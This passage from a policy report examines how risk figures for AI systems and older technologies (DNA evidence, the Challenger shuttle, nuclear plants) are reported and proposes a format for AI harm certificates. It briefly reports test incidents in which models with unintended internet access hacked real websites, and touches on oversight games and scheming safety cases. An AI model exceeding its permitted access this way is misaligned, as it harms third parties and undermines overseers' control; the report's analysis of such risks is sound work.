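Specialists also overlooked a condition on the number. The figure for a coincidental match applies only if the laboratory made no mistake, yet testimony in one American case put the rate of false matches as high as 0.7 per cent, which is 7,000 times one in a million. An official who remembers the certificate's 10⁻⁶ but forgets the 5 per cent chance that the bound fails would make the same error. Lindsey and colleagues chose the court cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such errors are.

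Hoffrage and colleagues report in *Communicating statistical information* (2000) that experts, like most people, struggle to combine probabilities but do considerably better with counts of people or cases, such as "About 60 people in this country would match."

### How safe was the space shuttle?

On 28 January 1986, a seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix on the shuttle's reliability, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000,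 NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

The estimates for the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, show the same pattern in more detail.

| Source | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
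| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made a rough estimate of his own. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so his estimate works out to at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions, not counting the faults engineers already knew about.

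Management did not base its figure on such a calculation. A NASA document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers seem to have used the success rate they required as their estimate.

The shuttle's full flight record supports the engineers. NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39 per cent.

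Poor numeracy doesn't easily explain a thousandfold gap between managers and engineers in the same organisation, because the managers could have asked the engineers. Feynman suggests that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He doesn't choose between these explanations. Engineers also disagreed among themselves, with the manufacturer's engineers far more optimistic than NASA's.

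NASA changed its rules for certifying engines in ways that concealed the problem of cracked turbine blades. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, and then dropped the doubling for some turbine blades. The new limit for those blades was 1,375 seconds, a running time at which engineers had already found cracks. Finally, officials argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke in two, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

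An AI developer could loosen a harm certificate in a similar way. Raising α to exclude model C, or narrowing the definition of class S, could lower the bound without making the system safer. The headline would still be true under the new definitions.

Feynman found no such decline in how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. NASA could therefore keep its standards when people outside the development team had the job of finding faults.

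### Which errors can a better format fix?

A clearer format can help people with the arithmetic, as the side-by-side display and the impact calculator did for federal officials. In the public sample, people with better number skills were also more sensitive, which supports the idea that difficulty with the arithmetic was part of the problem.

Format helps less when a rule turns a number into a decision. The FBI had a policy of concluding that a suspect was the source of a DNA trace if fewer than 1 in 260 billion people would have the profile. An analyst could understand that this policy ignores laboratory error and still have to follow it. *Perils of Prudence* describes a rule of thumb at American health and safety agencies that favours caution. If one set of assumptions implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another implies 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure even if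 it were much less likely to be accurate.

In the three-model example, an official following that practice would use the upper bound instead of the best estimate. An experimenter might record this as a hundredfold error, even though the official had read the numbers correctly. A certificate that specifies whether a legal limit applies to a best estimate or an upper bound can reduce confusion, but only the regulator can change the rule.

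Bias from having a stake in the answer is the hardest to correct. Surveys found that toxicologists working for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, though all had scientific training. People who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for industry, so the surveys don't prove that employers changed anyone's mind. Rewriting NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000 as "10 in a million" would not have made it more accurate. Printing it beside the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300 would at least have shown readers that the figure was disputed, but someone independent of management would have had to collect both numbers.

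### What nobody has tested

When England's Environment Agency was considering adding probabilities to flood warnings, it commissioned a review, *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk* (Kashefi and Walker, 2009). The review found little research on warnings for the public and even less on warnings for professional partners, such as the emergency services.

The studies they did find mostly used stand-ins for real decision-makers. In one, participants ran a road-salting company in a game, and made more money at less risk when the temperature forecast included its uncertainty. In another, ten students of atmospheric science made better decisions about wind warnings when they had probabilities. A third project consulted real flood managers, who regarded uncertainty as a normal part of the job. They had little time, so they used whatever information they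 could find and interpret quickly. They worried more about how local people saw flood risk than about gaps in the science.

The newer experiments tested real officials, but with much larger probabilities or none. Regulators do not appear to have judged a probability near 10⁻⁶, or an upper bound calculated from a set of models, in any published experiment. The Paris study used model forecasts, but for outcomes that most participants thought fairly likely. EPA officials have received upper bounds near one in a million for decades, but the record of their decisions doesn't show whether they mistook the bounds for estimates.

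Recruiting officials is difficult. Spohn and colleagues emailed more than 227,000 local government employees and received 1,713 responses, a rate of 0.7 per cent. Vivalt and Coville had to interview people during coffee breaks and lunch. Far fewer officials approve reactors or aircraft, and fewer still might one day approve AI systems, so a study of them would probably need their agencies' cooperation.

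## How is the risk from AI systems reported today?

When officials ask how dangerous an AI system is, they usually get a one-word rating, such as "low", or a description of what the system can do. Some people do give probabilities, but most of these concern the fate of humanity or one kind of attack, so they can't be compared with the bound in the example certificate. Two researchers have proposed a certificate that states a numerical bound, but it covers something much narrower than harm.

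### From "very low" to "low"

In 2025 Anthropic reported a "very low but not negligible" risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their developers' intentions with catastrophic results. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe. This explanation specifies a type of harm, but "significant" is no easier to turn into a number than "very low".

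Anthropic used the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its size. In June 2026, Anthropic described the risk from its next models as "low" in the summary of their system card, the document that accompanies a release. Anthropic (2026) then corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the card. In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change.

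In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the August increase to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes tests in which models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. He says the report's argument points to a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic raised it to "low" out of caution. The IPCC would have kept the likelihood the same and lowered the confidence, but a single-word rating can't show which of the two has changed.

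None of these headline ratings includes a probability or a period of exposure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses words to express likelihood in the headings of its supporting claims. For example, it rates severe misalignment that is widespread in a model's behaviour but undetected as "very unlikely", and rates the catastrophic harm such misalignment could cause, if it exists, as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

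The report multiplies the chance of each problem by the harm expected if it occurs and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would stop 60 per cent of the harm. If "very unlikely" means a 10 per cent chance, the top of the IPCC's range, the remaining risk is 4 per cent of the harm expected from such misalignment. If it means a 1 in 10,000 chance, the remaining risk is 0.004 per cent, so readers who accept the whole argument could still disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

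Outside reviewers provide some check. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August rating, but it was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

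### What a capability threshold measures

OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their safety policies around capability thresholds, and Anthropic uses them too. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

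OpenAI's definition of severe harm could almost serve as class S in the example certificate. But OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model could do, and the probability of harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) therefore call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model raises that chance to 1 in 10,000 for anyone it helps. If it helps everyone, it adds an average of 0.09 successful attacks a year. If safeguards prevent it from helping 99 per cent of the attackers, it adds 0.0009. The model has the same capability and would cross the same threshold in both cases, but the added risk is 100 times lower with the safeguards.

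In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does.

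Thresholds have a practical advantage over probabilities because a company can test whether a model finds software flaws without guessing how many criminals will use it. The promise attached to a threshold can also be more specific than a rating of "low". But the promise is weaker if the company can move the threshold. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in its August report, and Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. NASA loosened its rule for turbine blades, which is a reason to ask for a public record of such changes.

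Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so if they all became more dangerous together, none would appear to exceed its limit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

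### What European and Californian rules require

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code asks for estimates of systemic risk but lets the developer choose the form. Ziosi and colleagues list the Code's examples, which include a score such as "moderate", a probability rated "unlikely" with an impact rated "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The example certificate would fit the last format if someone estimated the harm in euros, but a company could also comply by using only verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high".

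The Code also requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the level the company considers acceptable. The margin should allow for models that improve after testing, tests that underestimate a model's ability, and safeguards that people bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds often have no margin. The Code does not set an acceptable probability, and Jackson and colleagues note that it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

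California's SB 53 defines the harm more precisely, as an incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

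California's law applies to a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident. A 1 in 100 chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both be foreseeable, and the law sets no probability below which a risk stops being material. A certifier could use the law's definition of the harm but would need another source for a probability limit.

Neither set of rules specifies how to add risks together. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers mostly decide separately whether each type of risk is acceptable, without stating a method for judging the total. They also found no specific guidance on how to present a risk estimate so that it is useful to decision-makers and conveys the uncertainty.

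### Quantitative models of misuse

Some researchers calculate the risk from misuse. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray, a co-author of their report, developed with others for scenarios such as a criminal group using AI to attack small businesses. The modellers first estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They base these figures on past attacks where possible. Experts then judge how far an AI model's scores on standard tests should change each figure, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from their estimates to produce a range for the expected damage per year. Researchers have used the method for nine types of cyberattack.

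These models usually assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Under that assumption, an attack with five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at the first step guaranteed success at the rest, the attack would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with pumps that could fail together. Measuring the dependence isn't easy, because five quantities have 10 pairs to consider and ten have 45.

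Because experts are scarce, some modellers have used AI models to produce estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the models producing the estimates resemble those being assessed.

An important warning for harm certificates came from a workshop with 22 specialists. Many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk, because a risk model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include. Suppose three separate scenarios have probabilities of 4, 3 and 2 in 100,000. The total is then at least 9 in 100,000, and every scenario the modellers missed adds to it, so it would be wrong to report this figure as an upper bound.

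Even "at least 9 in 100,000" could be wrong. If the experts' three estimates are too high, the total could be lower despite the missing scenarios. The bound in the example certificate also doesn't cover routes to harm that its models omit.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models, perhaps averaged with weights that reflect how well each has predicted events, as weather forecasters do. But there are no past AI catastrophes to base the weights on. An average also isn't an upper bound, so Bengio and colleagues used the highest prediction instead. Jackson and colleagues accept that enforcing a limit may need an upper-bound estimate, while a rougher figure may be enough to choose between safeguards. Two models can give different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

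### Experts' probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known numbers about AI risk are experts' personal probabilities that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about this risk. The worried group, all specialists in AI or related risks, began with a median probability of 25 per cent by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with good records on other questions, began at 0.1 per cent. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. This shows that informed people can discuss a disagreement at length and still keep most of it, but the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, because of how the participants were chosen.

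Wording affects these probabilities too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the second outcome is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more probable. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a typical answer evidently isn't precise to within a factor of two.

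The sceptics' 0.12 per cent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 16 in a million per year, which is 16 times the example certificate's upper bound. The sceptics were estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe from all AI, including systems that don't exist yet, while the certificate covers harm of class S from one system, so the difference doesn't mean that the certificate is too optimistic.

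### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly advanced AI. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark argued that if several companies published their figures and roughly agreed, governments would have a reason to cooperate on safety.

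Tegmark put the constant above 90 per cent for a race to build such systems. The estimate drew on research he had done with Joshua Engels and others on games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They calculated that, with a large gap in ability, supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 per cent in three others. Losing such a game is very different from losing control of the world, and the 90 per cent estimate depends mostly on how one infers the risk of the second from the first.

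The history behind the name shows how easily tiny probabilities are misreported. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly less. So three in a million was the most Compton would accept, but people have often repeated it as the physicists' estimate. News coverage of Tegmark's proposal gave it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

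There may never have been an estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected Buck's account and said the calculations had shown that the atmosphere could not ignite. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy a reaction would produce with the energy it would lose. They found that the losses were always greater, which gave a margin of safety rather than a probability. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

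Tegmark's critics could say that the probability of losing control is just as hard to calculate. His best reply is probably that companies already act on some view of that probability, and publishing a figure would let others examine the assumptions behind it.

### A certificate from repeated tests

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate much closer to the example in this report. A public authority first decides how often a system may fail and under what conditions the limit applies. The developer then uses a statistical test to show that the system meets the limit.

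They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. They say no major jurisdiction has yet chosen such a figure for AI. Polls haven't produced one either. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems, and its survey question did not cover what probability of harm would count as "safe".

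Levy and Perl illustrate the second stage with a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The authority's conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The tester starts with a photo that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy, the system gives every possible answer a confidence score, and the tester records the highest score given to a wrong answer.

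If these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. The tester repeats this for many photos and averages the results. The last step is to add a margin t for the chance that the sample of n photos was unrepresentative. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of the true average exceeding the sample average by t or more is at most

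exp(−2nt²)

The system passes if the average plus the margin is within the limit. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour as the limit and say that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the size, which is very large. If the limit is treated as a rate per photo, even a system with an average of zero would need the following samples for 99 per cent confidence.

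| Limit on the failure rate | Photos needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Photos needed with a sharper inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

At a million photos per second, the largest sample would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the sharper inequality needs far fewer photos. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and don't report testing a real one.

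Even with a larger sample, the method would still rely on the bell curve. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean. Among 1,000 altered copies, only one or two would normally score more than three standard deviations above it, so the tester would have no data in the part of the curve used for the estimate. In an earlier check on a language model, the method estimated a probability of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 times as large as a probability of one in a million.

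The unit of a failure rate also matters. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of one in a billion per picture would mean about one failure in 10,000 hours. That is about 100,000 times the limit of one in a billion per hour, though missing a pedestrian in one picture needn't cause a crash.

The certificate's bound also leaves out several sources of risk. The test starts from photos that the system already classifies correctly, so pedestrians it misses in perfect conditions don't count. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and any conditions outside those the authority chose. Random sampling can miss a rare combination of conditions that reliably causes failure. The bound covers wrong answers rather than injuries, so someone would still need to work out how often a wrong answer leads to harm.

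The method works less well for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until the scores do follow one, and stating which conditions the certificate no longer covers. A newspaper could easily report that a model passed without mentioning the excluded conditions.

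Even so, the proposal improves on a rating of "low" in that another tester can repeat the test with the same limit and conditions, and a failure would invalidate the certificate. Levy and Perl also want the car to monitor its surroundings and switch to a safe manoeuvre, such as stopping, when conditions go beyond those in the certificate. It is less clear what an AI system could monitor to detect that no model in set M is adequate.

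## How should an AI harm certificate be written?

A harm certificate should state its upper bound, a best estimate, what both figures cover, and an allowance for the possibility that every model used to produce them is wrong. Most of this takes only a line or two. The allowance is harder because it can raise the bound a hundredfold or more, and someone has to guess two of its numbers.

### If every model is wrong

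Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the possible flaw alone contributes a probability of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

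The same reasoning gives an overall bound for a harm certificate:

P(harm) ≤ (1 − e)u + ev

Here u is the upper bound on the probability of harm if at least one model is adequate, e is the probability that none is, and v is an upper bound on the probability of harm in that case. For the example certificate, u is 10⁻⁶. If e and v are both 0.01, the first term is about 1 in a million and the second is 100 in a million, so the overall bound is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the case where no model is adequate, which the certificate's own figure leaves out. The assessor should also choose a cautious value for e, because otherwise the result will be an estimate rather than a bound.

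Ord and colleagues defend counting only errors that raise the risk. They argue that when a probability is already close to zero, it can hardly be any lower, so almost any mistake that matters will push it up.

They also collect evidence on how often arguments fail. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers would probably be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It had treated the earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody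 would be alive to observe the earth's destruction. The corrected risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

None of these error rates comes from the field of AI. A model of how people will respond to an AI system is probably less reliable than a model of particle collisions, so e may be higher than 1 per cent.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce e. If two teams each have an independent 1 per cent chance of lacking an adequate model, the chance that both will lack one is 1 in 10,000. If the certifier uses the higher of the two teams' bounds, say 10⁻⁶, the overall bound falls to about 2 in a million. But teams that use the same data may well make the same mistakes, as the IPCC assumes when it downgrades its model ranges.

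### Who could supply e and v?

Part of e can come from the mathematics. In the three-model example, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues allows about a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails. Like a confidence level, this figure describes how often the method fails across many data sets, not the chance that this particular result is wrong, so including it in e is a judgement. If the certifier includes it and adds 1 per cent for the possibility that nobody thought of the true theory, e is 6 per cent. With v still at 1 per cent, the overall bound is about 6 in 10,000.

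The rest of e has to come from people, and one way to organise their judgements is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence to place in a small piece of one, the argument that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. This argument had seven parts, each of which could be wrong. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. With lower illustrative values, one method of combining them gave 20 per cent confidence and a more cautious one gave zero.

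By that standard, an e of 5 per cent would be an achievement. If v is 1 per cent, reducing the second term of the formula to one in a million would require an e of 1 in 10,000, which means about 99.9986 per cent confidence in each of seven independent parts.

Every extra claim that carries some doubt also lowers the calculated total, so a careful argument with many small steps can score worse than a careless one with three steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore agree with the developers of their method that such figures are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute values.

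A developer has an interest in a low e, so someone else should supply or at least check it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in its main claim, or which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers would identify the weakest parts themselves before seeing the developer's answer. The Google DeepMind safety case under review did not include an analysis of how much confidence its claims needed.

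Ord and colleagues call v the hardest term to estimate, and think few people would dispute that we have very little idea of its value. For an AI system, limits that don't depend on the models help somewhat. A system that can't spend money or reach the internet has fewer ways to do harm, even if the models have missed something. The regulator could also set cautious default values for e and v and let developers replace them with evidence, much as the EPA uses its straight line by default.

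### What to print if nobody can

If nobody can defend a value for v, the cautious choice is 1, which assumes that harm is certain if the models are wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive the same formula by imagining an expert who will say only "I am 99 per cent sure that the probability of failure is below this figure" and working out the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the statement. The resulting requirement is very severe, because an expert who wants to claim an overall probability of 1 in 1,000 needs 99.91 per cent confidence that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000. With v at 1 and e at 6 per cent, the overall bound for the example certificate would also be about 6 per cent.

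The bound improves quickly once the system has run without harm, because a system that was certain to fail would already have done so. Suppose 100,000 copies run for a year and harm nobody. If each copy counts as an independent test, the method of Bishop and colleagues lowers the overall bound from 6 per cent to about 1.2 in a million. If the copies share all their faults, the whole year counts as a single test and the bound is still about 1 in 65. The calculation also requires that the software and its uses stay the same. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends this method to experts who can state somewhat more of their beliefs, which makes the worst case less extreme.

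If nobody will supply e either, the certificate should state that there is no overall bound. The certifier can still use the formula to work out how small e would have to be for the system to meet the legal limit. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and v at 1 per cent, e would have to be below about 1 in 1,100. An official who can't estimate e may still be able to judge whether a value that low is believable. Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If the world would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that have to rule on such experiments.

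Regulators have accepted a weaker safety claim before because confidence in the stronger one was too low, though they did not use a formula. In the early 1990s, the software that would shut down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this weaker claim, and later tests supported it. But Bishop and colleagues note that nobody established how confident the regulators were, or needed to be.

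### What else to print, and why

The table below gives the rest of the format. "Experiment" means that studies of other risks, usually much more probable ones, support the element. "Precedent" means that regulators or lawmakers have done something similar, which doesn't prove that readers understood it.

| Element | What to print | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | An event of a stated size that outsiders could recognise | Precedent: California's law counts deaths, injuries and dollars |
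| Exposure | Figures for one system and for all systems together | Precedent: the Reactor Safety Study gave both |
| Time span | The period that the decision covers | Experiment: people saw more danger in a 30-year flood risk than in a yearly one |
| Kind of figure | "Upper bound" or "best estimate", and which one the legal limit applies to | Precedent: the EPA's rule against separating a number from its description |
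| Best estimate | One number, if the assessor has weights for the models | Experiment: fewer readers then thought the extremes of a range were likely |
| Range | Both ends as numbers with the same denominator | Experiment: numerical ranges cost little trust, and shared denominators make sums easier |
| Models used | What they cover, what they omit and how the assessor chose them | Precedent: the EPA's policy on explaining default assumptions |
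| Evidence rating | Separate ratings for the calculation and the models | Precedent: British nuclear rules require independent checks to build confidence |
| Expiry | A date, and any changes that end the certificate early | Precedent: nuclear operators must renew their licences |
| Dissent | Who disagrees and why | Argument alone |
| Allowance for wrong models | e, v, who supplied them and the overall bound | Argument alone |

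The first elements mostly involve replacing vague terms. When Barrett and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's safety case for their fictional robotics company, they had the company replace the undefined term "severe harm" with a numerical threshold. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the same system can look safe when its risk is stated per conversation and dangerous when it is stated per year. It also notes that a cautious regulator might use the upper end of a confidence range, while one who wants to avoid needless rules might use the lower end. This is a policy choice, and readers need to know which one the certifier made.

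The description of the models should also identify the exact system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a report card that records the date, the assessors, the system's version and the assumptions. If assessors still disagree after discussion, the report card uses the highest estimate, so its figures are closer to upper bounds than to best estimates.

A useful model for the evidence rating is the AI Risk Report Card that Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, which puts a rating of "strong", "moderate" or "weak" knowledge beside a range of probabilities. Even a careful team should report weak knowledge if it has very little data, so a weak rating is no criticism of the team. A long argument should also usually be rated lower than its parts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method that Barrett,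 Fox and colleagues used, suggests that 15 to 25 "high" ratings might combine to only "medium".

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose approving an AI system for a fixed period, having auditors watch for evidence that invalidates the safety case, and letting regulators revoke the certificate. They also recommend that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Printing dissent may make the certificate somewhat less credible, as in the medicine experiment, but without it a regulator could miss a disagreement as large as the one at NASA over the shuttle.

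### The example certificate, rewritten

Here is a technical entry for a regulator. The definition of class S, the reviewers and the expiry terms are invented, and the other figures come from the three-model example and the calculations above. A denominator of a billion is unfamiliar, but it lets every probability per system be written as a whole number.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | One or more deaths that would not have happened without the system |
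| Best estimate | 10 in a billion per system per year |
| Range across models | 1 to 1,000 in a billion per system per year |
| All 100,000 systems | On average 0.001 systems a year cause a death (best estimate), and at most 0.1. A shared fault could make many fail in the same year |
| Models | A (weight 55%), B (44.5%) and C (0.5%), with α = 0.005. They do not cover several systems acting together |
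| Allowance for wrong models | Up to a 6% chance that no model is adequate, and then up to a 1% chance of harm per system per year. Overall bound: about 600,000 in a billion |
| Legal limit | 10,000 in a billion. The top of the range meets it, but the overall bound does not |
| Evidence | High confidence in the calculation, low confidence in the models |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the software or its permissions change |
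| Dissent | One of four reviewers would refuse the certificate because of what the models do not cover |

The row on the legal limit is the one an official would have to argue about. The original certificate would have passed without comment.

The technical entry is more complete than the original sentence, but most members of the public would not read it. Even an official learns from it that confidence in the models is low without learning why, so the entry has to come with the full argument. A public statement could be much shorter:

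> The company wants to run 100,000 of these systems. Its computer models predict that together they would cause about one fatal accident in 1,000 years on average, and at most one in ten years. Reviewers put the chance that the models are wrong at up to 6 in 100, in which case there could be as many as 1,000 fatal accidents a year. The permit would last one year. One of the four reviewers voted against it.

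This leaves out the risk from a single system, which a customer would want to know, and the lower end of the range. It also leaves out the weights, the possibility of a shared fault and the harm that the models omit. "One in 1,000 years" may make the danger seem remote, an effect that long intervals had in one health study.

The figure of 1,000 accidents a year is a bigger problem, because it comes from v, the least certain number in the certificate, and is the number newspapers would print. A warning that the systems "might be much more dangerous" would avoid the figure, but vague warnings reduced trust more than numerical ones did in the experiments on official statistics. The regulator could also reduce the figure by limiting the first permit to 1,000 systems. The worst case would then be 10 fatal accidents a year, and a harmless year would be some evidence for a larger permit.

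### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that probability is often the wrong tool for AI catastrophes, because ignorance matters more than randomness. Lohn would have experts report two other numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

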